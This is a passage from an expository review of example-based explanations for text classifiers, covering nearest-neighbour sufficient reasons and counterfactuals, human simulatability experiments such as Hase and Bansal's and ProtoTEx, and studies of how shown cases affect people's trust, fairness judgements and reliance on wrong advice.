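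High consistency alone is weak evidence that an explanation is informative. A system that showed the same toxic comment beside every toxic decision, and the same harmless one beside every other decision, would score 1. The measures are also hard to estimate when explanations rarely repeat. In a test on film reviews, highlighting every word scored 0, although its true value was 1, because no two reviews had the same explanation. Sets of five neighbours also rarely repeat, and the problem gets worse as k or the case base grows.

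### Which words decide the vote

Dodge prefers explanations that show what would change a decision. A nearest-neighbour classifier can provide these too. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, by Barceló and colleagues, studies two kinds of explanation for these classifiers. A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the label, whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual is a changed input that gets a different label, ideally with as few changes as possible. In one of the paper's examples, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 4 makes the nearest case a 9.

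Consider a tiny classifier that checks only whether a comment contains "idiot", "clown", "vote" and "party", and copies the label of the stored comment with the fewest differences. It has two cases:

| Comment | idiot | clown | vote | party | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You vote like an idiot" | yes | no | yes | no | Toxic |
| "Vote for a clown at the party" | no | yes | yes | yes | Harmless |
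| New: "Only an idiot would vote for that clown" | yes | yes | yes | no | Toxic |

The new comment differs from the toxic case in one word and from the harmless case in two, so it gets the toxic label. To test whether some features are a sufficient reason, the program keeps them fixed, copies all the others from each case with the opposite label, and classifies the result. If only "idiot" is fixed, copying the other features adds "party" and makes the comment harmless. If the absence of "party" is fixed too, the label cannot change, so these two features together are a sufficient reason. Deleting "idiot" or adding "party" alone would change the label.

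LIME could not have found that adding "party" would make the comment harmless, because it only deletes words already in the comment. A moderator may be puzzled by this result until they see the stored harmless case about a party clown.

How hard these explanations are to compute depends on the distance measure and k. When distance is the number of differing yes-or-no features, as in this example, finding the smallest change that alters the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. Checking a sufficient reason is fast for k = 1 but hard for k = 3 or more. With Euclidean distance, both tasks are manageable when k is small. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard in every setting that Barceló and colleagues studied. In practice, for k = 1, their programs handled hundreds of features and thousands of cases in under two minutes.

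Euclidean distance is a common choice for embeddings, but an embedding's features are numbers that a reader can't interpret. A program can instead delete each word in turn and repeat the vote, much as Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber did to score words. It can then show which deletions would change the label and which stored cases would decide the new label.

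## Whether examples help people predict a classifier

Experiments on simulatability, or how well people can predict a classifier's output, take two main forms. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the classifier's output, then predict the output for an altered version of the input. For example, they might see that a network labels "Only an idiot would vote for that clown" as toxic, then predict whether it would still do so if "idiot" were changed to "optimist".

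In a fair test, people see explanations for some inputs and predict the classifier's output for others, or for altered versions of the explained inputs. Otherwise, the explanation can reveal the answer. If people see the five stored comments whose labels are counted to classify a new comment, they can predict the result just by counting those labels. LIME's display can also reveal the answer because it may include the predicted probability.

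Knowledge of the task can also raise people's scores. If a network is right about 80% of comments, anyone who can recognise a toxic comment will predict its output correctly about 80% of the time without learning anything about the network. If the network is wrong on half of the test comments, that person's score drops to 50%, and they need some idea of when the network makes mistakes to do better.

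Few researchers run any test on people. Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers in their survey that adequately tested whether showing cases made a model easier to interpret. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability, or 0.7%, included some form of human study. Some of the existing tests are very small. *InterroLang* (2023) reports a simulation test with six participants, four of whom had helped write the paper.

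### Five kinds of explanation compared

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first simulation tests to avoid both of these problems and to measure how well the same people did before they saw any explanations. One task used a network that labels extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a network that predicts from a table of personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right 81% and 83% of the time, but the researchers chose the test inputs so that each network was wrong on half of them. They compared five kinds of explanation:

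- LIME listed five words or attributes with their weights.
- Anchors, a later method from the researchers who developed LIME, gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the prediction very likely to stay the same.
- The decision boundary method changed the input one step at a time until the prediction flipped, and showed the network's score at each step.
- The prototype method showed the most similar prototype, the score of the predicted class, and up to six words or attributes that contributed most to the match.
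- The composite combined the other four.

The prototype method is a classifier in its own right. It keeps the layers of the original network that encode the input and replaces the output layer with 40 prototypes per class for reviews, or 20 for the table. The score of a class is

score(c) = max exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²), taken over the prototypes p of class c

where g(x) is the embedding of the input. The closest prototype therefore decides the label alone, whereas in ProtoTEx all 20 contribute. In the composite, the prototypes only helped to explain the original network, as in a twin-system.

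The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded three of them, and ten took a second test with a different dataset and explanation. This gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers, with about four tests for each combination of dataset and explanation.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw each input with its true label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

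The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
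| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on the income table (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Even if no explanation had any effect, we would expect about one of the 20 to reach significance by chance, so the result for prototypes is encouraging but weak. On film reviews, no method clearly helped, but the intervals are so wide that prototypes could have raised accuracy by 13 points or lowered it by six. Halving the width of the intervals would take roughly four times as many participants.

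Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them beside the input. In the forward test, participants could not look back at the examples, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. The counterfactual test is closer to how a moderator would use a case-based display, which would show the stored comments next to the new one.

The prototype may not have caused the improvement. The display also included the class score, and participants could have inferred from a low score that a small change would flip the label. Practice is another possible cause, because every participant made the second set of predictions after the first and no group repeated the test without explanations. But practice alone probably didn't help much, since accuracy in the forward test hardly changed with three of the methods and fell slightly with prototypes.

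In one successful item, a review said that a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two, and the models labelled it positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". The closest prototype was another review that criticised a film and then partly defended it after a "but", and the display marked "but" and "funny" as important to the match. Participants could see that the altered version kept both words. With prototypes or LIME, five of six answers correctly said that the label would stay positive, compared with three of six before.

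Another item turned "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" into a nearly meaningless sentence about a "teary" film with "devoid events", and the prediction changed to negative. The prototype was a review praising a first-time director, and the display marked no words as important, so readers could not tell what the two reviews had in common or which changes would stop them from matching. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 answers were right. Odd wording is typical of the altered reviews because a program wrote them, so the test partly measured how well people could predict the model on text that no reviewer would write.

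Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. These ratings did not predict whether participants answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. On the income table, prototypes had the lowest average rating of the five methods. A developer who only asked users which explanation they found clearest could therefore choose one that doesn't help them predict the model's output.

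### Predicting ProtoTEx

Das and colleagues tested ProtoTEx with workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 540 responses about 20 sentences. ProtoTEx had correctly found propaganda in five, missed it in five, correctly found none in five, and wrongly reported it in five. The researchers told participants that the model was wrong half the time so that they would not trust it too much.

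In one task, participants saw a sentence alongside five training sentences and predicted whether ProtoTEx would call it propaganda. The five were either the ones closest to the five most influential prototypes or chosen at random. People were right 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones. Das and colleagues put random guessing at 40%, because the five answers were two degrees of yes, two degrees of no, and "I have no idea".

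Most of this difference seems to come from people being more willing to answer when they saw ProtoTEx's examples. With random examples, 23.3% said they had no idea, compared with 8% for ProtoTEx's. Among those who made a prediction, about 56% were right with random examples (43.3 out of 76.7) and 54% with ProtoTEx's (50 out of 92). Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would also have scored 50% overall, as would someone who recognised propaganda perfectly and assumed that ProtoTEx did too.

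Participants shown ProtoTEx's examples correctly predicted the model's output 57% of the time when the model was right and 43% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they had no idea 13% of the time and predicted the opposite output about 44% of the time, so the examples gave them almost no ability to anticipate its mistakes.

The test also had no group that saw the sentence without examples, which matters because random examples can be worse than none, as they were in the study's other task. In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) also measured simulatability for a prototype network, on film reviews and question-sentence pairs, and found its prototypes more helpful than random ones. Their networks worked best with about 1,000 prototypes, so showing a few training texts leaves out nearly all of the comparisons behind a label.

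### Recognising propaganda with ProtoTEx's help

In the other task, participants judged for themselves whether a sentence contained propaganda. Das and colleagues gave them definitions and examples of four types, including loaded language and exaggeration. Participants who saw only the sentence were right 59% of the time, compared with 44% for those who also saw five random training sentences. Two other groups saw ProtoTEx's examples, either alone or with its prediction.

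With both the prediction and the examples, accuracy was 84% when the model was always right and 26% when it was always wrong. With the examples alone, it was 38% when the model was always wrong. Das and colleagues simulated these conditions by subsampling the answers afterwards. They counted only answers about sentences that ProtoTEx had labelled correctly for the model that was always right, and only answers about sentences it had mislabelled for the one that was always wrong. To simulate a model that was right 75% of the time, they mixed the two sets of answers in that proportion and got 67%.

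The model was right on half the sentences people saw in the experiment. The average of 84% and 26% is 55%, so people did slightly worse with the display than without it. By the same arithmetic, the display would start to help once the model was right on about 57% of sentences. But this assumes people would treat a better model the same way. If they had heard that it was right 90% of the time, they would probably have followed it more often, including when it was wrong.

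The comparison with the unaided 59% may also be unfair, because that figure appears to cover all 20 sentences, while the 84% covers only the ones the model got right. If those sentences were also easier for people, part of the improvement came from the choice of sentences. Comparing the groups on the same ten sentences would avoid this.

No group saw the prediction without examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the examples. A person who copied the prediction would have scored 100% with the perfect model and 0% with the one that was always wrong, and the actual scores were much of the way towards those extremes. The examples had some influence of their own, since people who saw only examples were also misled when the model was wrong, as people are by wrong advice in other domains.

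### Assigning recipes to clusters

Showing people a whole case helped most clearly in an experiment with recipes. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014) describes a method that groups unlabeled items into clusters and describes each cluster by one real item, the prototype, and a set of important features. In a collection of recipes, the method found a chili cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose important ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato.

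The model assumes that the items in a cluster tend to copy the prototype's important features and vary freely in the others. For each feature, it gives every possible value v a weight:

g(v) = λ(1 + c) if the feature is important and v is the prototype's value, and λ otherwise

With λ = 1 and c = 50, settings that Kim and colleagues used in several tests, the prototype's value gets a weight of 51 and every other value gets 1. If beer is important to the chili cluster, the model's initial estimate is that about 98% of the cluster's recipes (51/52) contain beer, as the prototype does. An item's features can also come from different clusters. The program starts from random assignments and repeatedly revises the clusters, prototypes and important features to fit the data.

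In the experiment, 24 people answered 16 questions each. Each question listed a recipe's ingredients, without its name or instructions, and asked which of four to six clusters the recipe belonged to. Half of the questions described each cluster by the ingredients of its prototype, and the other half by an equally long list of the top ingredients found by LDA, a standard method for discovering topics. Participants were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA's lists, a highly significant difference. They took about 32 seconds per question with either and did not prefer the prototypes, so they seem not to have noticed how much more accurate the prototypes made them.

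The ingredients in a real recipe belong together, so people may recognise the dish more easily from a recipe than from a list of ingredients that are common in the cluster. Every participant used both displays, so differences between people affect this result less than they affect Hase and Bansal's results.

But participants learned to recognise a kind of dish, which is different from predicting a classifier. Two people, one of them Kim, labelled the recipes by hand, and their labels matched both models' assignments exactly. Anyone who identified the dish correctly therefore matched the models too, and the test contained no model errors to predict. When Kim and colleagues used their method to classify text, a support vector machine made the final decision from the cluster weights, and the participants never saw that classifier.

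### Judging similarity by analogy

A user who sees a similar case may not know why the system rated it as similar. Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, tried to explain such ratings with other pairs of texts. Their model measures the distance between the embeddings of two sentences. For a sentence about men playing soccer on a beach and one about boys doing the same, the explanation shows three other pairs and the model's rating of each. One pair describes two people making snow angels and two children making snow angels, and the model rates these sentences as similar. A reader may conclude that changing adults into children has little effect on the rating.

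A program chooses these analogies by looking for pairs of sentences that the model places about as far apart as the original two. It also subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair and checks whether the differences point the same way. A third term in the calculation favours variety among the pairs.

In the experiment, 41 people, mostly with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics, predicted whether the model would rate two sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. They answered 30 questions about ten sentence pairs, each shown with three of five kinds of explanation. With analogies, they were right more than 80% of the time. They did significantly worse with another method, which found typical examples for each sentence separately and then paired them. For a system that compares texts, examples that show the same relationship may therefore be more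 useful than examples that resemble each text separately.

The 80% is hard to interpret because the experiment had no condition without an explanation. People already have a sense of which sentences are similar, and the model was built to match that sense. The analogies can also reveal the answer, since the program picks pairs with nearly the same distance as the original. All three pairs for the soccer sentences were labeled "similar", which was the right answer.

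Ramamurthy and colleagues checked whether people had just copied these labels. Following the majority of the three labels would have been right only 40% of the time. When all three labels agreed, participants chose that label in 43.2% of answers overall, and in 71.2% when the analogies came from the full method. This is good evidence that people didn't just copy the labels, though they could have relied on their own sense of similarity instead.

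The word-based explanations in the same study had a more obvious flaw, which was that they could give away the answer participants were meant to predict. In one, participants read that the sentences "appear somewhat similar", followed by the words that differed. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the better of the two word-based methods and analogies, but several participants commented that they had simply chosen the stated answer. One added that the analogies, unlike the words, had helped them understand why the model rated the sentences as it did.

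### Word senses

No published experiment appears to test whether labelled example sentences help people predict what a word sense disambiguation system will choose. Some systems do display such sentences. *Unsupervised, Knowledge-Free, and Interpretable Word Sense Disambiguation* (2017) describes an interface that shows uses of each sense and the context words that led to the choice. In *Interpretable Word Sense Representations via Definition Generation* (2023), annotators read up to five uses of a word in one sense and compared two computer-written labels for that sense, but they did not predict what any system would choose.

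The closest experiment is in *Which Evaluations Uncover Sense Representations that Actually Make Sense?* (Guo, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2018), which tested models that discover a word's senses from unlabelled text. Crowdworkers read a sentence containing an ambiguous noun and chose which of three groups of ten related words best matched the noun's sense. The test covered 50 nouns with five sentences each, and three people judged each sentence. A model counted as correct if at least two of them picked the same group as it did.

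Agreement was 28.0% and 44.5% for two earlier models and 50.0% for the researchers' own. Three people guessing at random would meet this standard about 26% of the time, so the weakest model's senses were almost useless to readers. Duplicate senses seem to have been the main cause of confusion, but groups with few words in common could also confuse people, as one earlier model's groups for the noun "question" did.

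When Guo and colleagues removed duplicates from their model, agreement rose to 75.2%, but they filled the gaps with dummy senses made from random numbers to keep three options for each word. People could probably rule these out easily, which made the test easier. The crowdworkers were also disambiguating the words themselves, so they could agree with the model without learning anything about how it works.

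A better test for labelled sentences could use the BERT-based vote described earlier. Participants would see several uses of "bank", the sense the system chose for each, and the stored sentences that decided the choice. They would then predict the system's choice for new uses, half of which it gets wrong. A control group would see the same uses and choices without the stored sentences. If the stored sentences helped, participants might learn that a military setting can make the system treat two different senses of "bank" as similar, and predict some of its errors.

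### Language models as stand-ins for people

Because experiments on people are slow and expensive, some researchers now use models as the participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict a classifier's labels from texts with explanations, and another from the texts alone. The difference in their accuracy is an estimate of how useful the explanations would be to people. However, the first model may pick up patterns in the explanations that no human reader would notice, so a large difference doesn't show that people would benefit.

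A large language model can also take the participant's place without such training, but it can usually do the task already. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that when the prompt named the classes, language models did only slightly better with concept-based explanations than without them. The models seemed to solve the classification task themselves instead of using the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both people and language models make predictions before and after they see an explanation, but it tests explanations that a model writes about itself, not retrieved examples.

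Hiding the class names makes this shortcut harder to use, and could also improve experiments on people. If the shop's categories were labelled only A, B and C, participants would have to work out what each one contained from the stored messages. They could still guess that A meant billing after reading a few complaints about double charges, so the test would also need messages that the sorter puts in the wrong category.

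## Whether examples improve decisions, trust and acceptance

People who see the cases behind a label may find it more convincing, accept it as fair, or make better decisions with it. These effects can conflict, because a display that leads people to accept every answer improves their decisions when the system is right but worsens them when it is wrong. Most of the best-known experiments used images or tables of personal details, so we can only infer how their results apply to text.

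### How convincing people find cases

The earliest favourable result comes from tabular data. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003) tested a case-based system that predicted drinkers' blood alcohol levels. Participants saw predictions with the case of a similar past drinker, with a rule, or with no explanation, and rated how convincing each prediction was. They found predictions significantly more convincing with cases than with rules. However, a high rating is desirable only when the prediction is right, and an average over all predictions does not show whether participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones.

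Cunningham and Nugent later warned, in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2009), that users shown only the nearest case may not see why it is relevant. In 2006, Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh had already tested showing a case closer to the boundary between the two answers instead. People preferred that case for decisions about admitting children with bronchiolitis to hospital, but not for blood alcohol or for a third medical task.

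*Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, used the blood alcohol data to test whether it matters how people reach the case. Some participants entered all of a drinker's details at once. Others answered questions one at a time until the system found the best match, so they could watch the search narrow. After each prediction, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave good information about the decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future. The analysis covers 89 people, who each judged 12 drinkers. About 90% of them had a background in science or engineering.

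Watching the search made no significant difference to any rating. Each participant saw four versions of the display: the nearest case alone, the same case with a table of similarities and differences, the same comparison in sentences, and the nearest case over the limit beside the nearest one under it. Ratings of the first three did not differ significantly. The fourth, which added a counterexample, scored about 0.3 points lower than the nearest case alone for convincingness and 0.26 lower for trust.

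Gates and colleagues expected the counterexample to help by showing people how far the nearest case applied. But about half of the 12 predictions were wrong, and participants did not know this, so lower trust may have been the better response. The ratings did depend on whether the prediction was correct. Gates and colleagues think wrong predictions lowered them, but they leave this for further study. No group saw rules or a bare prediction, so the experiment compares ways of showing cases and does not test whether cases are better than other explanations.

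Gates and colleagues find the lack of any effect from watching the search encouraging for systems that learn their similarity measure, because an opaque measure may not make people rate the explanation lower. By the same reasoning, good ratings would not show whether a display explains why a case was the nearest.

### When people call cases unfair

Other experiments asked people whether a decision about a person was fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote short stories in which a computer refuses someone a loan or a promotion, denies them the cheapest car insurance, or freezes their bank account. The explanations came in four styles:

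- Case-based explanations described one similar person from the past and what happened to them.
- Sensitivity explanations gave the change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income.
- Influence explanations listed how strongly each fact counted for or against the person.
- Demographic explanations gave statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation.

In one online experiment, 325 people read 12 stories, and each person saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. The style made little difference to most ratings of fairness. In another experiment, 65 people read about someone whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each explaining its decision in a different style. Case-based explanations scored consistently lower than sensitivity explanations, and sometimes lower than the other styles, on whether the process was fair and the factors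 appropriate. People therefore disliked case-based explanations mainly when they could compare the styles directly.

Interviews with 19 people suggest why people rated the explanation styles differently. One participant, told about a past employee who had done badly after promotion, objected that other factors might explain that employee's results. Some found sensitivity explanations more useful because these told the rejected person what to change. The styles also differed in length and format, which may have affected the ratings.

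*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested the same four explanation styles with a real classifier, a logistic regression that used tabular data to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend and was right about 67% of the time. Each of the 160 crowdworkers saw one style and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. The case-based explanation usually gave the number of past defendants with identical recorded features and the percentage of them who had the predicted outcome.

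Case-based explanations again ranked last, but the evidence is weak. After adjusting for people's attitudes to machine learning and to the use of race, Dodge and colleagues found only marginally significant differences from influence explanations (p = 0.06) and demographic explanations (p = 0.08). Participants complained that there were too few matching defendants or that the percentage was too close to half.

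The choice of defendants made such complaints more likely. In two of each participant's six trials, changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction of the model trained on the original data. Only about 2% of the test cases were like this. Their predictions were very close calls, so the matching past defendants were likely to be evenly split.

A low fairness rating was also reasonable for those defendants, since race could decide the outcome. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others. The gap was larger with case-based explanations than with influence explanations, although this difference was also marginal (p = 0.07). Sensitivity explanations exposed the problem most clearly. Choosing the style with the highest average rating might therefore lead a developer to use one that hides unfair decisions.

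### Whether faithfulness explains the dislike

Su and colleagues reply to both studies that none of the case-based systems people disliked gave faithful explanations. They are right, because Dodge and colleagues' classifier was a logistic regression, and Binns and colleagues invented their explanations and had no classifier. But unfaithfulness could have lowered the ratings only if participants could detect it or see its effects.

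In Dodge and colleagues' study, some participants could see examples that contradicted the prediction, because the identical past defendants did so for 16% of the test data. A simple majority vote among those defendants would have prevented this. For 24% of the test data, though, between 45% and 55% of the identical defendants had the predicted outcome. A faithful display of a close vote would look much the same, and people would probably still object that only a little over half of the cases supported the prediction.

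The reply does not work for Binns and colleagues' study. Their participants read that the decision "was based on thousands of similar cases from the past", so as far as they knew, the system did decide by cases. They still rated this explanation lower than the alternatives when they saw them side by side. Some objected to judging one person by what other people had done. A faithful case-based system does judge people this way, so learning that the explanation was accurate would confirm their complaint.

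The favourable blood alcohol results came from systems that decided by cases, which is consistent with the reply. However, those experiments also concerned a less contentious question than bail or loans, and they compared cases against different alternatives.

A better test would use inputs that a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network label identically. Everyone would see that label and the same five cases. Half would learn that the cases had determined the label, and the other half that a separate search had found them afterwards. Any difference between the two groups' ratings would then come from what people believed about the role of the cases. Testing whether faithfulness has practical benefits would require people to use both systems for long enough to encounter contradictions and errors.

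### Following advice that is wrong

Ratings also do not measure what people do with an explanation. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Evaluating XAI*, using tabular data about an imaginary diabetes patient. A fictitious system advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, based on facts such as the temperature, hours of sleep and planned exercise. One group saw the rule behind the advice. Another saw a similar past situation in which the same advice had proved correct, and a contrasting one in which the opposite advice had proved correct. A third group saw only the advice.

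The system made mistakes because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, a higher dose was correct above 26 °C, but the system recommended one for heat only above 31 °C. Forty-five people, none of them diabetic, first made 18 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. The system's advice was correct for 12 of the 18. They then made 30 more decisions without feedback.

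People given examples followed the advice significantly more often than people given no explanations (p < 0.001), as did people given rules (p = 0.049). The difference between examples and rules was not significant. Neither kind of explanation significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

An experiment with only about 15 people in each group could easily miss a moderate benefit, and the group with examples had the highest average accuracy. Dodge's description of the result as essentially no effect other than misleading users is therefore too strong.

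Examples can make people's decisions more accurate without improving their understanding. Suppose the advice is right in 20 of 30 decisions, and examples make people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. They gain four correct decisions where the advice is right and lose two where it is wrong, so their accuracy rises by about seven points although they are no better at recognising mistakes. If the advice were right in only 10 of the 30, the same examples would lead them to make two fewer correct decisions overall. To separate persuasion from understanding, researchers need to report how often people follow right advice and wrong advice separately.

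In a second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, with 45 other people, neither examples nor rules significantly improved people's predictions of the system's advice in new situations. Only rules helped them identify which fact had decided the advice. Van der Waa and colleagues note that a longer learning period might have favoured examples, because people need time to infer a threshold from individual situations.

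### Neighbours that make errors look better

Experiments on images of handwritten digits suggest that showing people similar cases can also mislead them by making a model's errors seem less wrong. In 2021 Kenny, Ford and colleagues asked people to judge whether a neural network had labelled digits correctly, and showed some of them the most similar training images, which a twin-system had retrieved. When the network was wrong, people who saw these images still recognised the error but rated the answer as less incorrect than people who did not see them. The images had no such effect on ratings of correct answers. Trust fell as people saw more errors.

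If the network reads a badly written 4 as a 9, the nearest training images may be 9s that look very similar to it, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. This may help a developer who wants to know why the network failed, but it could make someone who has to catch errors too lenient.

Everyone in that experiment had known the digits since childhood. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, repeated the task with 96 English speakers, using both ordinary digits and digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Participants first saw a typical image of each digit with its label. They then judged 21 answers in each script, nine of them wrong, each shown with three similar training images. The ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 5.

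| | Familiar digits, network right | Familiar digits, network wrong | Kannada digits, network right | Kannada digits, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How correct people rated the answer | 4.80 | 2.15 | 4.26 | 3.15 |
| How often people judged it correctly | about 100% | 77% | 90% | 43% |
| How helpful they rated the examples | 4.77 | 3.49 | 4.37 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent | 11.5 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 15.4 |

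People had serious trouble recognizing the errors in Kannada. The percentages seem to leave out neutral ratings, so 43% means that people who gave a non-neutral rating accepted a wrong answer more often than they rejected it. Yet they rated the examples for these errors at least as helpful as those for errors in the familiar digits, and they spent no longer on them.

Ford and Keane conclude that examples help people confirm correct answers in an unfamiliar script but don't help them spot errors. Their experiment cannot establish either effect, because everyone saw examples. It does show that examples do not make up for not knowing what separates one class from another, since three similar Kannada digits are of little use to someone who doesn't know which small stroke turns one digit into another.

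Something similar may happen with text. A native speaker can often see that a retrieved use of "bank" has the wrong sense, but a language learner may see only that the two sentences share a word. In the system for classifying biomedical terms, a reader who cannot tell a hormone from a receptor would probably miss a bad match.

### Decisions about text

Van der Waa and colleagues mention two earlier studies of spam filters. People preferred a filter that worked from examples to one that worked from rules, but they preferred explanations in the form of rules. If both results hold, people would choose the example-based filter, but a faithful explanation of how it works would give them examples instead of the rules they prefer.

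In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, a task on which people do little better than chance without help. Some participants saw similar reviews from the training data, and others saw the review with important words highlighted. Without the classifier's label, these explanations improved accuracy only slightly. Showing the label raised accuracy by more than 20% in relative terms.

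When people saw the classifier's label, adding an explanation led to about the same accuracy as telling them that the classifier performed well. The explanations may therefore have worked mainly by encouraging people to follow the label. Following it helped on this task because the classifier was much more accurate than the participants. It would be a poor policy on texts where the classifier often failed. ProtoTEx's propaganda labels, for example, misled people when the labels were wrong.

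More favourable evidence comes from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, published in 2023 by Valerie Chen, Vera Liao and colleagues. They compared explanations that scored features with ones that showed examples, on one task with tabular data and one with short biographies. Feature scores did not improve decisions and made people rely too much on wrong predictions. Examples led to better decisions than feature scores did, and helped people and the system together do better than either did alone.

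Chen and colleagues trace the difference to how people use their own intuition to overrule a system. A set of cases can give them grounds to do so. If a classifier labels a biography as a surgeon's, but the most similar biographies are of a nurse, a dentist and a surgeon, the reader has a reason to doubt the label. A list of weighted words such as "hospital" and "patients" gives no such reason, because these words fit all three professions. Showing only cases with the predicted label would remove this advantage.

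### Why the results differ

The studies asked people to judge different things, such as how convincing a blood alcohol prediction is or whether a refused loan is fair. Every scenario in Binns and colleagues' study ended badly for the person concerned. People might object on grounds of human dignity when a platform removes someone's post because it resembles other people's posts, but they are unlikely to do so when a shop sorts messages into billing and delivery.

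The results also depend on what cases are compared with. Cases did better than rules in Cunningham and colleagues' experiment and better than feature scores in Chen and colleagues', but worse than sensitivity explanations in Binns and colleagues'. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and a past applicant's details show that only indirectly. The results for people who see a single style are probably more relevant to most products, since users rarely get four explanations of the same decision. However, Binns and colleagues point out that someone who applies to several lenders could well be able to compare explanations.

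Expertise affects both how people use an explanation and how well they judge the answer. Ford and Keane describe research by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations of a decision-support system raised trust among people who knew the subject but not among people who didn't. They also describe a study by Nourani, King and Ragan in which experts who saw the system's errors early trusted it less than experts who first saw correct answers, while novices overestimated its accuracy despite seeing many errors. An experiment on crowdworkers may therefore be a poor guide to how lawyers or professional moderators would use the same cases.

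Accuracy determines whether persuasion helps, as in the insulin example. The error rate that researchers choose for an experiment can also make the same display look useful or harmful. About half of the predictions in Gates and colleagues' study were wrong, as were 43% of Ford and Keane's. Such rates are good for testing whether people notice errors, but are a poor guide to how well people perform on average with a classifier that is right 95% of the time.

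Accuracy also matters when an organisation chooses between a case-based classifier and a slightly more accurate black box. Su and colleagues argue that users may not notice a small loss of accuracy, citing a rule of thumb from Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of information retrieval, that people notice only improvements of 5% or more. This is plausible for someone reading a few labels, who might well prefer the system that shows its cases. But a platform that labels a million comments makes 10,000 more mistakes for each percentage point of accuracy it loses, and the people whose comments it mislabels will notice.
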